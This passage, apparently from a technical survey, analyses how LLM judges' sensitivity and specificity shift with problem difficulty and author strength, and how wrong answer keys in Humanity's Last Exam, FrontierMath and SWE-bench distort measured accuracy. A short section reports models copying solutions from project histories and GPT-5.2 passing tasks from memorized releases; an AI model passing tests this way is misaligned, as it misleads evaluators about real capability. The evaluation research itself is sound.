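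### Judges that solve the problem and compare

A simple model shows why sensitivity and specificity respond differently to difficulty. Suppose a judge solves a problem correctly with probability s and accepts only answers that match its own. When its solution is wrong, it matches the wrong answer it is marking with probability m. Then

sensitivity = s

specificity = 1 − (1 − s) × m

In mathematics, m is small because two wrong answers are often different numbers, as with the AIME questions in LiveBench. Specificity therefore stays high even if the judge can solve almost none of the problems.

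With only a few options to choose from, two wrong answers match more often. If wrong choices are spread evenly over n options, m is 1 / (n − 1). The model then predicts the following balanced accuracies:

| Type of question | m | Judge solves 10% | Judge solves 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three options | 0.50 | 32.5% | 70% |
| Ten options | 0.11 | 50% | 78% |
| Open answer, no matching errors | 0 | 55% | 80% |

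Zhou and colleagues give this explanation for the judges' balanced accuracy on hard language-reasoning questions, which was below 50%, worse than guessing. Some of these questions have only three options. A judge that never solved them would accept no correct answers and reject half of the wrong ones, for a balanced accuracy of 25%. (The paper's appendix says that such a judge rejects a wrong answer when both models chose the same option, but it would reject one only when they chose different options.) The effect did not appear in mathematics, where answers are open-ended, or on the college-subject questions, which have ten options.

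In the simple model, balanced accuracy falls below 50% exactly when s is less than 1/n, that is, when the judge solves fewer questions than it would by guessing. The hard questions were those that models answered correctly in fewer than 30% of attempts, while guessing would succeed 33% of the time with three options and 25% with four. This cutoff selects questions that mislead models, and probably also some with wrong answer keys.

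### Solving ability is not enough

Averaged over all problems, models that solved more problems were also better judges, as Tan and colleagues had found on JudgeBench. On mathematics problems of medium difficulty, which the models solved in 40% to 50% of attempts, balanced accuracy rose steadily with the judge's solving ability. But on hard ones, which they solved in 10% to 30% of attempts, it rose at first and then levelled off near 65%.

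Zhou and colleagues attribute this plateau to the judges' limited ability to solve hard problems. In their tests on mathematics problems with a success rate of 20% to 30%, Qwen2.5-72B solved about 40% and Qwen3-32B about 60%, but both judges had a balanced accuracy of roughly 70%.

Under the simple model, a judge that solves 40% of open-answer problems should score 70%, which fits Qwen2.5-72B. One that solves 60% should score 80%, or 76% if a fifth of its wrong solutions matched the answers it was marking. Qwen3-32B therefore seems to have judged less accurately than it could have by solving each problem and comparing answers. It may have accepted some wrong answers because their reasoning looked sound. The percentages are approximate, but they suggest that inability to solve the problems only partly explains the plateau.

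On the easiest problems, where models succeeded in at least 90% of attempts, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B could both solve nearly every problem, but their balanced accuracies when judging answers differed by about 10 points. A team that chose a judge by testing whether it could solve the gold problems would have missed this difference.

### Wrong answers from stronger models

Specificity fell sharply when stronger models wrote the answers. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers written by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those written by Qwen3-32B, a much stronger model. The drop was similar for nearly all the judges and in all three subject areas. Sensitivity changed little, and was mostly above 70% for answers from weak models and approached 100% for those from the strongest.

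Harder problems do not explain the fall, because Zhou and colleagues compared authors on the same problems. They used only problems on which every model had given at least one wrong answer, and took one wrong answer per problem from each author. Errors in the answer keys could explain some of the fall, because a strong author is more likely to give a right answer that a mistaken key marks as wrong. But since each problem counted equally for every author, if 10% of the keys were wrong, they could account for at most 10 of the 51 points.

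A more likely explanation is that stronger models make fewer obvious mistakes. GPT-4.1 mini checked 98,782 wrong answers for self-contradictions, basic errors of arithmetic or fact, and missing final results. These were less common in answers from stronger models. In Zhou and colleagues' examples, a strong model makes one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and reasons consistently from there. A judge that looks for contradictions or bad arithmetic will not find the mistake.

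A gold set whose wrong answers come from weak models will therefore overstate specificity on a strong model's answers. Suppose the strong model is right 80% of the time and the judge accepts 95% of its correct answers. For every 100 answers, the verdicts would be as follows:

| Specificity | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
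| 68%, measured on the weak model's errors | 76 | 6.4 | 92% |
| 17%, on the strong model's errors | 76 | 16.6 | 82% |

Based on the gold set, the team would expect the judge to raise the share of correct answers from 80% to 92%, but the share would rise only to 82%. Adding harder problems to the gold set would not fix this if weak models still wrote the answers. The team would need to label some of the strong model's own answers, and repeat the labeling when a new model replaces it.

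Zhou and colleagues measured this kind of filtering directly. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-27B outscored the smaller Gemma2-9B by 10.3 points before filtering, but by only 2.5 points after GPT-4o removed the answers it judged wrong. The filter helped the weaker model more because its errors were easier to catch.

The strength of an answer's author can change which judge has the higher specificity. On language-reasoning answers from the strongest author in that comparison, Qwen2.5-7B rejected more of the wrong answers than GPT-4o, a much stronger model, though both rejected fewer than half. GPT-4o still had slightly higher balanced accuracy because it accepted more of the correct answers.

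The relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the answer also matters. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied 37 models on nine benchmarks and tested 21 of them as judges of their own answers, answers from the same model family, and answers from other families. Compared with weaker solvers, better solvers accepted a larger share of the wrong answers from themselves and their own family, and a slightly smaller share of those from other families.

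Some of the fall from 68% to 17% could therefore have occurred because the judge resembles the stronger author, since the same developer made Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. That resemblance can't explain why judges from other developers also rejected fewer of the strong models' errors. But a gold set whose wrong answers all come from other model families may overstate how well a judge will catch errors from its own family.

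### Judges that reason at length

Most judges in the main experiment gave fairly short explanations. Zhou and colleagues also tested Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B in a mode that produces much longer reasoning before the verdict. Sensitivity still rose as problems got easier, but this time specificity also rose in all three subject areas. A gold set of easy problems would therefore overstate both measures for these judges.

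Longer reasoning reduced the effect of author strength but did not remove it. Both judges still rejected fewer wrong answers from stronger authors, though the drop was smaller than for the other judges.

Newer models have since replaced all the judges in this study. The strongest judges of early 2026 scored over 90% on JudgeBench, so the plateau near 65% is not a limit for current models. Testing whether newer judges show the same pattern would require harder problems and wrong answers written by stronger models.

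### The claim of a 20-point loss on hard items

Reference answers make grading easier, but even judges that have them can do much worse on hard items. Gupta and Joshi write that general language models lose about 20 points of accuracy on such items, while the best systems lose 8. The claim comes from *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a standard test set and a hard one.

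The standard set has 1,000 questions, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. For the hard set, 18 models wrote about 1.45 million answers, and five LLM judges graded them. Yan and colleagues selected answers on which the judges split three to two, then had at least two people label a sample of these. The final hard set has 1,000 answers, 291 correct and 709 incorrect.

| Evaluator | Standard set | Hard set | Change in points |
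|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83.3% | 54.7% | −28.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.8% | 71.8% | −24.0 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2% | 72.6% | −20.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.2% | 86.6% | −8.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.9% | 87.9% | −8.0 |
| CompassVerifier-32B, trained to check answers | 92.6% | 87.9% | −4.7 |
| math-verify, a program with fixed rules | 67.0% | 76.0% | +9.1 |

The 20-point figure matches GPT-4o's loss, and the 8-point figure matches that of gpt-oss-120b, which is also a general model. Across all 21 general models that Yan and colleagues tested, the loss ranged from 8 to 42 points, with a median of 23. Their text gives 72.4% as the highest score on the hard set, 20% below the standard set, but their results table includes several higher scores. That claim may be left over from an earlier version of the paper.

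Yan and colleagues selected the hard items using disagreements among five judges, including Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B, and this almost determines how those five score on the set. When five judges split three to two, at most three can be right, so their average accuracy on these items can't exceed 60% unless some of them change their verdicts. In the published results, the five averaged 60.6% on the hard set and 91.1% on the standard one. That 30-point drop is therefore weak evidence of how they would do on hard cases chosen in another way.

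GPT-4o was not one of the five, so its drop in accuracy is better evidence. The change in the share of correct answers explains little of the drop. Even if every error GPT-4o made on the standard set was accepting a wrong answer, raising the share of wrong answers from 50% to 71% would lower its accuracy only from 93% to 90%. The remaining drop of about 18 points must come from harder items. But GPT-4o's 72.6% accuracy is barely above the 70.9% that an evaluator would get by rejecting every answer.

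The changed proportions of correct and wrong answers could entirely explain why math-verify, a program that checks mathematically whether an answer equals the reference, was more accurate on the hard set. If it accepted 45% of correct answers and rejected 89% of wrong ones in both sets, its accuracy would be 67% on the standard set and 76% on the hard one. These rates are only inferred from the totals, but they are consistent with Gupta and Joshi's report that rule-based checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers.

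Many of the judges' errors in VerifyBench involved matching an answer to its reference. On the standard set, GPT-4o correctly judged 95% of numerical answers overall but only 87% of those with several values. Judges often rejected a correct list because its values were in a different order, or a correct formula because it was not simplified. A gold set of difficult problems with simple numerical answers would miss these errors.

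### Hard items chosen in other ways

Building hard items without reference to the judges' mistakes avoids the selection problem in VerifyBench. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes one hard subset built this way and another built with reference to those mistakes. GPT-4o expanded the correct answers to questions in medicine, law, science and other fields into short explanations. It then wrote a flawed version of each, with a false fact, a reversed argument, an exaggerated claim or a missing qualification. Seven judges picked the better answer from each of 2,092 pairs, which the researchers also presented in different styles, lengths and orders.

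On the full set, most judges scored above 90% on most measures. The researchers then selected 245 items on which at least one of the seven judges was wrong. On this subset, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall score, 89.7%, but it detected missing qualifications in only 59.2% of the relevant items. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, scored 11.3 points higher on this measure despite a lower overall score of 80.5%.

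Items that seven judges sometimes get wrong will naturally produce lower scores, and chance errors help to decide which items qualify. The other subset is more useful for that reason. For this one, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote 139 pairs to make them harder, without using the judges' results. The two judges that were best at noticing missing qualifications again ranked low overall, among the bottom three of seven. (Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the seven, so it may have had an advantage or disadvantage on items it had rewritten.)

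These results suggest that the kinds of flaws in the answers matter, as well as how difficult the cases are. If answers that omit needed qualifications are common in the target cases but rare in the gold set, a team could pick the wrong judge even if the two sets had the same average difficulty.

Item response theory does assume a single scale, at least in its simpler versions. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading*, applied it to 17 open models with up to 14 billion parameters. The models graded students' short answers to science questions against a reference answer, using five labels such as "correct", "contradictory" and "partially correct or incomplete". The researchers extended the Rasch model to allow for graders that do unusually well or badly on a particular question:

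P(grader i is right about answer j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_i − b_j + u_iq))

Ability θ and difficulty b work as before, and u_iq is the grader's adjustment for question q.

When the researchers sorted the answers into five equal groups by difficulty (b), accuracy fell from each group to the next harder one. In the hardest fifth of one dataset, accuracy ranged from 2.1% for Llama-3.1-8B to 16.6% for Gemma-3-12B, below the 20% expected from random guessing among five labels.

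The decline proves little, because the same grading errors determine both the difficulty estimates and the measured accuracy. If all the answers were equally hard and each of the 17 graders were independently right 60% of the time, sorting the answers by how many graders happened to be wrong would still produce an apparent decline, from about 77% in the easiest fifth to 43% in the hardest.

Other results show the differences in difficulty are largely real. When Cong and colleagues estimated difficulty separately from two halves of the grader group, the two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.79. Harder answers also tended to differ more in meaning from the reference answer. Some answers in the hardest group may have wrong or debatable labels, though, which would make different graders appear to fail on the same items.

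The rate of decline differed between graders, but each grader's rate was fairly consistent across the two datasets, with a correlation of 0.84. A team might therefore learn something about how a grader performs on hard cases by testing it on a related task. The overall score was a poor substitute for that test, because graders with similar scores sometimes had very different rates of decline.

People and models agreed little on hard cases in Cong and colleagues' study of news summaries, so difficulty estimated from models' errors may be a poor guide for human graders. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) measured whether seven judges' ratings stayed consistent when the prompt changed and whether they matched human ratings. A judge could rate consistently and still be less accurate on hard cases.

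### Programming problems and their test cases

Models' accuracy as judges does not always fall as problems get harder. In *Coding Triangle*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) asked models to judge test cases for 200 problems from AtCoder, a programming contest site that labels its problems A to F in rough order of difficulty. Each test case consisted of an input and the output that a correct program should produce. On the official test cases, QwQ-32B was up to 90% accurate, with similar results at all difficulty levels.

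This may be because a judge can often work out the output for a small input by following the rules of the problem, even if a program would need a clever algorithm to handle large inputs quickly. Zhang and colleagues left out test cases longer than 200 characters, which would have removed many of the inputs too large to work through this way.

The official test cases are all correct, so the 90% measures only sensitivity, and a judge that accepted everything would score 100%. When models judged test cases they had written themselves, most of their mistakes were accepting incorrect ones. The result is still notable because sensitivity fell with difficulty in Zhou and colleagues' experiment, but it does not show that QwQ-32B could recognise a wrong test case for a hard problem.

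Judging whole programs gave a different pattern. DeepSeek-V3 became steadily less accurate on programs written by people as the problems got harder. On its own programs, its accuracy fell on medium-difficulty problems and rose again on the hardest. Zhang and colleagues interpret the rise as a sign that the model can recognise its own mistakes on very hard problems.

The same rise could occur without any improvement in judging, because models get most of the hardest problems wrong. In this invented example, specificity stays the same and sensitivity falls throughout:

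| Problems | Share of programs that are correct | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 95% | 80% | 93.5% |
| Medium | 50% | 70% | 80% | 75% |
| Hard | 10% | 50% | 80% | 77% |

Accuracy rises from medium to hard problems because more of the programs are wrong, and this judge is better at recognising wrong programs than correct ones. The results for weaker models' programs fit this explanation. DeepSeek-V3 was also more accurate on the hardest of these problems than on the medium ones, and most of its correct verdicts on the hardest were rejections.

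## Audits of answer keys in expert-level tests

A wrong answer key makes a correct verdict look like an error. If wrong keys are more common among hard questions, an evaluator's measured accuracy will fall with difficulty even if it judges easy and hard cases equally well. Since 2025, researchers have audited several tests written to challenge experts or the strongest AI models and reported faults in roughly 15% to 40% of the questions. Those percentages have different denominators, and not every fault is a wrong key.

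### Humanity's Last Exam

Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly academics and people with graduate degrees, wrote the 2,500 questions of *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). Contributors first had to show that leading models of the time failed their question. Every model had to fail a question with an exact answer, and all but one had to fail a multiple-choice question. About 13,000 questions passed this test and went to reviewers with graduate degrees in the field, who did not have to verify a solution fully if doing so would take more than five minutes.

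In 2025, FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI agents for scientific research, audited the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that independent subject experts and an AI agent that searches the literature checked the answers. Published research contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* gives the first figure as nearly 29% and reports that FutureHouse released a smaller, vetted set of questions.

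Phan and colleagues replied in a revised version of their paper. They had several experts review a set of biology, chemistry and health questions, let the question writers defend their answers, and found disagreement on about 18%. The figure would have been 25% if one dissenting reviewer had been enough to flag a question, a rule they consider close to FutureHouse's. In several cases, one reviewer knew of evidence confirming the answer that the others had missed, such as a decades-old paper. They also point out that some questions draw on contributors' own experiments, which a literature search may not find, and that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option.

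Much of the gap between 18% and 29% may therefore come from the rule for settling disputes. A single reviewer may be mistaken, but a question writer has a stake in the original answer. An answer that only its writer can confirm is also a weak basis for marking an evaluator wrong.

Phan and colleagues had experts check a sample of 300 questions from the whole exam, removed or revised questions with similar problems, and then checked a new sample of 300. They estimate the remaining disagreement at 15.4%, with a range of about 11% to 20% from sampling error.

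*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed all 2,500 HLE questions. Outside experts judged the question, the answer and the worked solution separately, AI models attempted each question eight times, and experts at Alibaba made the final decisions. They confirmed 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some revisions changed only the worked solution, which does not affect scores, so 1,143 is not the number of wrong answer keys.

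Their results allow an estimate of how many revisions affected scoring. On the text-only questions, the corrections raised GPT-5.2's accuracy by 9.95 points overall and by 38.04 points on the questions whose wording or answer had changed. If nothing else contributed to the gain, the changed questions make up 9.95 / 38.04, or 26%, of the set. The same calculation gives 26% for four of the other six models, and 24% and 29% for the remaining two. Some of these changes only repaired notation, but the 26% also excludes any wrong keys among the uncertain questions.

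The same figures show how hard the changed questions really were. The last column below is an estimate that assumes a share of 26%.

| Model | Changed questions, before correction | Changed questions, after correction | All other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 14% | 52% | 40% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19% | 49% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20% | 50% | 46% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% | 47% | 31% |

Before correction, these questions looked like some of the hardest in the exam. Afterwards, the models did at least as well on them as on the rest. Most of their apparent difficulty came from faulty wording or wrong answer keys.

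The figures in the column for "other" questions may be too low because that group includes the uncertain questions, some of which probably have wrong keys too. The auditors also used models' answers as evidence, which could have biased some corrections towards the models' usual answers. Several auditors work on Alibaba's Qwen models, which they tested on the exam.

One correction by Zhai and colleagues shows how hard it can be to decide that a key is wrong. In speculative decoding, a quick draft model proposes text and a target model accepts or rejects it. The question was what share of proposals the target would accept if both were the same model. The original key was "less than 1", because small numerical differences in the hardware can cause some rejections. The corrected key is exactly 1, the theoretical value. Most experts would probably expect the new answer, but the old one was a defensible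 description of real systems.

### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a collection of difficult, unpublished mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. Epoch AI audited the test itself. In a notice dated 11 May 2026, its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that a human review would follow. Epoch AI released a corrected version on 12 June, and its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* puts the share of problems with errors at 42%.

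A breakdown on the reference site systems-analysis.ru is consistent with that total:

| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 (the hardest) | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% |

The 42% of FrontierMath problems corrected in the v2 update is not a count of wrong answer keys, because the update changed problem statements as well as the way answers are checked. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose after the corrections but the ranking of models stayed broadly similar. If the same holds for evaluators, a flawed gold set may still identify the better of two evaluators even when both of their scores are too low.

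### Tests that grade programs

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bug reports and feature requests from open-source Python projects. A model has to change the code, and the answer key is a set of hidden automated tests that check whether the change is correct. OpenAI assembled the set in 2024 by having three software engineers review each of 1,699 candidate problems.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports a new audit of the 138 problems that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

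Of the 82 faulty problems, 49 had tests that demanded details a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests, for example, required a function named "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned. Another 26 had tests that checked for features the description had left out. In one case, the description covered a single bug, but the tests came from a code change that had fixed three. The remaining seven had other faults.

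The 59.4% applies only to problems that a strong model often failed. The 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of all 500, which is a minimum because nobody re-examined the other 362. o3 solved those consistently, so their tests must accept some solutions, but they might also accept incorrect ones. An audit that starts from failures will rarely find tests that are too lenient.

If all 82 problems were impossible to solve from their descriptions, a model with no inside knowledge could score at most 83.6%. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months, so faulty tests may explain much of the slowdown.

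OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after auditing that set too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the set). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%).

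These percentages are out of all 731 tasks, but the reviewers saw only the flagged ones. Any broken task that the filter missed counts as sound, which would make the percentages too low. But the engineers had no unflagged tasks for comparison, so it is unclear how often they would have found fault with an ordinary task.

Some broken tasks were too easy to pass. For 9.4% of the tasks in the set, the engineers most often chose lenient tests, which accept incomplete solutions, as the main fault. Such tests help explain how the best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro reached 80.3%, or 587 tasks, when the engineers found only 482 tasks sound. By that count, at least 105 of the passes were on broken tasks. Copying is another possible explanation. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already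 dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

OpenAI scores its own models on these tests, so it has an interest in showing that flaws in the tests caused the models' failures. However, it also reported flaws that made scores too high.

### Why wrong keys gather among hard questions

Few people can check the answer to a hard question. Any teacher can find a wrong answer in the key to a school arithmetic test, but checking a FrontierMath problem takes a specialist hours. Reviewers rarely have that much time. For Humanity's Last Exam, for example, the limit was five minutes.

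Choosing questions because models fail them raises the share of wrong keys, since a model will nearly always be marked wrong on a question whose key is wrong. Suppose that 30 out of 1,000 questions have wrong keys, and that models miss 10% of the 970 sound questions and 95% of the 30 with wrong keys. On average, they will miss 97 sound questions and 28.5 with wrong keys. If a test's builders keep only the missed questions, 22.7% of those will have wrong keys, compared with 3% of the original set.

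In general, if e is the share of wrong keys, and models miss a share w of the questions with wrong keys and a share s of the sound ones, then

share of wrong keys after selection = e × w / (e × w + (1 − e) × s)

Better models make the concentration worse, because they leave fewer sound questions in the set:

| Sound questions that models miss | Questions kept | Share with wrong keys |
|---|---|---|
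| 50% | 513.5 | 5.6% |
| 10% | 125.5 | 22.7% |
| 2% | 47.9 | 59.5% |

A similar calculation gives a plausible figure for Humanity's Last Exam. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts to write questions that the models would get wrong, and about 13,000 succeeded. If 3% of the attempts had wrong keys and 95% of those defeated the models, they would make up about 15% of the questions sent for review. The 3% is a guess, and some attempts were probably new versions of the same question. But the calculation shows that fairly careful writers could produce a test with many wrong keys. Prizes of up to $5,000 per question also gave contributors a reason to keep revising until the models failed, and an accidental mistake in the key would make them appear to fail.

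The same effect explains why OpenAI's 59.4% is so much higher than 16.4%. OpenAI audited the problems that o3 often failed, which were the most likely to have faulty tests. This is an efficient way to find faulty tests, but the resulting percentage is a poor estimate of how common they are overall.

### Whether harder tests have worse keys

The evidence is mixed on whether error rates rise with difficulty, as these causes suggest they should. In FrontierMath, the hardest tier had about the same share of faulty problems as the easier ones, but it contained only 50 problems, so its true rate could be from about 26% to 53%. In the hardest tier, 14% of problems had to be removed, compared with 2% in the easier ones, which may mean that errors in very hard problems are more difficult to fix.

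Easier tests have wrong keys too. The two wrong keys described in *Beyond Accuracy* were among 25 multiple-choice questions in a high-school statistics exam, a rate of 8%. The researchers found none among 40 questions from an introductory college test or eight from a doctoral exam, although they would have missed a wrong key that several models agreed with. In other easier material, 11.1% of ImageNet photographs had wrong labels, and Krumdick and colleagues had to correct 15 of 40 MT-Bench reference answers.

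Error rates also vary by subject. Zhai and colleagues report separate figures for the 1,832 questions that they did not confirm in their first stage. They judged 37% of these answers wrong in mathematics and 38% in biology and medicine. In physics, engineering and the humanities, fewer than 30% of the answers were clearly right, but most of the others were uncertain rather than wrong. These figures exclude the 668 confirmed questions, so the error rates are higher than those for the whole exam. Mathematicians can usually prove that a key is wrong, but in other fields an answer may depend on a convention or assumption that the question doesn't state.

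Difficulty is only one influence on the quality of an answer key, and it may matter less than how easily someone can check the answers, how much time the checkers had and how the builders chose the questions. A hard but old exam that thousands of candidates have taken could still have a reliable key, because candidates and teachers would have complained about mistakes.

### What wrong keys do to measured accuracy

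The earlier calculation for disputed items with doubtful labels also applies to a whole gold set. If an evaluator that gives right-or-wrong verdicts is correct on a share a of the items, and the labels are wrong on a share e, independently of the evaluator's mistakes, then

measured accuracy = a × (1 − e) + (1 − a) × e

If an evaluator's true accuracy is 90% and 20% of the labels on hard items are wrong, its measured accuracy on those items will be 0.72 + 0.02, or 74%. If only 3% of the labels on easy items are wrong, its measured accuracy on those will be 87.6%. Its accuracy will appear to drop by almost 14 points from easy to hard items, although it is 90% on both.

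The error rate in this formula is the share of wrong labels, which can be smaller than the share of wrong keys. For example, if half of 1,000 answers are right, both overall and on the 20% of questions with a wrong key, the 100 right answers to those questions will be labeled "wrong". Wrong answers will still be labeled correctly unless they match the wrong key. If none do, only 10% of the labels are wrong, and an evaluator with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity will have a measured accuracy of 82%. Its measured sensitivity will still be 90%, but its measured specificity will fall to 77%, because many of the "wrong" answers it accepted were right. An evaluator that seems too lenient on hard questions may therefore sometimes be accepting right answers that the key marks wrong.

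Wrong labels would have to be very common to explain the largest drops in the experiments on LLM judges. If an evaluator's true accuracy stayed at 90%, a quarter of the labels on hard items would have to be wrong for its measured accuracy to fall to 70%. The audits found faults in about a quarter of the questions in some tests, but not all of those faults would produce a wrong label.

High scores by other evaluators also limit how many labels can be wrong. If an evaluator does better than guessing and its mistakes are independent of the label errors, its measured accuracy cannot exceed the share of labels that are correct. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy on JudgeBench was at least about 92%, so probably no more than about 8% of the benchmark's labels are wrong. Even if 8% were wrong, GPT-4o's true accuracy would be about 70% instead of the measured 67%. Nearly all of the gap between GPT-4o and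 the best judges must therefore be real, unless the newer judges make the same mistakes as the answer key.

### When the evaluator and the key share mistakes

Let b be the share of items on which the evaluator and the label are both wrong. Then

measured accuracy = a − e + 2b

The gold set overstates accuracy when the evaluator repeats more than half of the key's mistakes (2b > e). The table shows an evaluator with a true accuracy of 80% and a gold set with 20% of its labels wrong.

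| Share of the key's mistakes that the evaluator repeats | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| One fifth (independent mistakes) | 68% |
| Half | 80% |
| All | 100% |

An evaluator that is wrong on a fifth of the items can get a perfect score if the answer key contains the same errors. This could happen if people build the key from the answers of a model similar to the evaluator, or if the key and the evaluator both rely on the same mistaken textbook.

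Errors in the answer key can also distort measured accuracy when the evaluator sees the key. The average accuracy of 96.5% in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's experiment, for example, measures how well the graders matched answers to the official ones for Humanity's Last Exam. A grader that followed a wrong key would get credit for accepting a wrong answer or rejecting a right one.

Training data can have the same effect. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a new parameter called "edit_only" that the task description did not clearly ask for. The model's reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from a later release of the software. OpenAI probed three models from different companies, and all three could reproduce parts of the original solutions or task descriptions. A judge that has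 memorized such material might approve solutions that resemble the original and reject others that work equally well, and faulty tests would count those judgments as correct.

Teams can look for wrong labels by examining the cases where the evaluator and the key disagree. *AutoVerifier* (2026) did this with 80 disagreements, 20 from each of four benchmarks, and sorted them into real errors by its automatic checker, unclear reference answers, questions with several valid answers, and probable mistakes in the key. The people sorting them did not see the checker's reasons, so a persuasive explanation was less likely to influence them. The paper kept the original labels when calculating scores.

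Correcting only the disagreements would make the evaluator's score too high, because the shared mistakes would remain. If reviewers settled every disagreement correctly, measured accuracy would be a + b. For the evaluator with 90% accuracy and independent mistakes, that is 92%, much closer to the truth than 74%. The evaluator that repeats all of the key's mistakes would have no disagreements to examine, so its score would stay at 100%. To find shared mistakes, reviewers also have to check a random sample of the cases where the evaluator and the key agree.

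## Statistical corrections and what they assume

Researchers often use an evaluator to estimate what share of a model's answers are correct. The share it accepts is a biased estimate, because the evaluator accepts some wrong answers and rejects some correct ones. Researchers can correct for both kinds of error if they have measured the evaluator's sensitivity and specificity on a gold set.

As in Collot and colleagues' comparison of models, if x is the true share of correct answers, then

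observed share = sensitivity × x + (1 − specificity) × (1 − x)

Solving for x gives

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for LLM judges. The denominator is Youden's J, so the formula only works for a judge that accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones.

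### Error rates from easier cases

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 90% on its gold set, but 75% and 60% on the hard cases it later grades. If half of the answers to those cases are correct, the judge accepts 75% of the correct answers and 40% of the incorrect ones, or 57.5% overall. The correction with gold-set values gives (0.575 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.85 = 55.9%, which removes only 1.6 points of the 7.5-point error.

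The size and direction of the remaining error depend on the true share:

| True share correct | Judge accepts | Corrected share | Error after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43.5% | 39.4% | +29.4 points |
| 30% | 50.5% | 47.6% | +17.6 points |
| 50% | 57.5% | 55.9% | +5.9 points |
| 60% | 61.0% | 60.0% | 0 |
| 70% | 64.5% | 64.1% | −5.9 points |
| 90% | 71.5% | 72.4% | −17.6 points |

In general,

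error = [(1 − x) × drop in specificity − x × drop in sensitivity] / J on the gold set

At 60% the two terms cancel, so a team that checked the correction on such a model would think it worked. The correction also shrinks differences between models. Two models with true shares of 50% and 70% would appear 8 points apart instead of 20.

Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that accounts for the limited number of gold items but not for a difference in difficulty. With 100 correct and 100 wrong answers in the gold set and unlimited judge verdicts, the interval around 55.9% would run from about 52% to 60% and exclude the true 50%.

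Measuring the error rates on hard cases would remove the bias, but the result could be very imprecise. J is only 0.35 on these cases, and the standard error grows as J shrinks. With 100 correct and 100 wrong hard answers, the interval would run from about 32% to 68%. Having people label 200 random target cases, without using the judge, would give an interval from 43% to 57%.

Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected estimate is more precise than human labels alone, assuming unlimited judge verdicts. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least 85%, and 85% is enough only when half the answers are correct. At 90% each, the corrected estimate is more precise if between 17% and 83% of the answers are correct. None of the seven judges they tested on votes from Chatbot Arena, including Claude Opus 4.6, met the condition. GPT-4.1 mini met it on AlpacaEval, an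 easier set of comparisons. Users' votes are partly a matter of taste, so the judges' measured error rates on Chatbot Arena probably overstate their mistakes.

Their main test also used Chatbot Arena. GPT-4.1 mini judged comparisons involving six older chatbots, and the researchers used a random 10% of the human votes as the gold set. Over 100 random splits, the correction brought the average error in each chatbot's win rate close to zero. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of splits, although they averaged 18 to 27 points wide. But the gold items were a random sample of the same comparisons, so they were as hard as the target cases.

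In a simulation, Lee and colleagues let the share of correct answers differ between the gold set and the target cases. The correction stayed unbiased, while several alternatives did not. But the simulation kept sensitivity and specificity the same in both sets, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that differences in answer length, style or prompts could break this assumption. Harder cases can also break it.

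### Reusing one model's error rates for another

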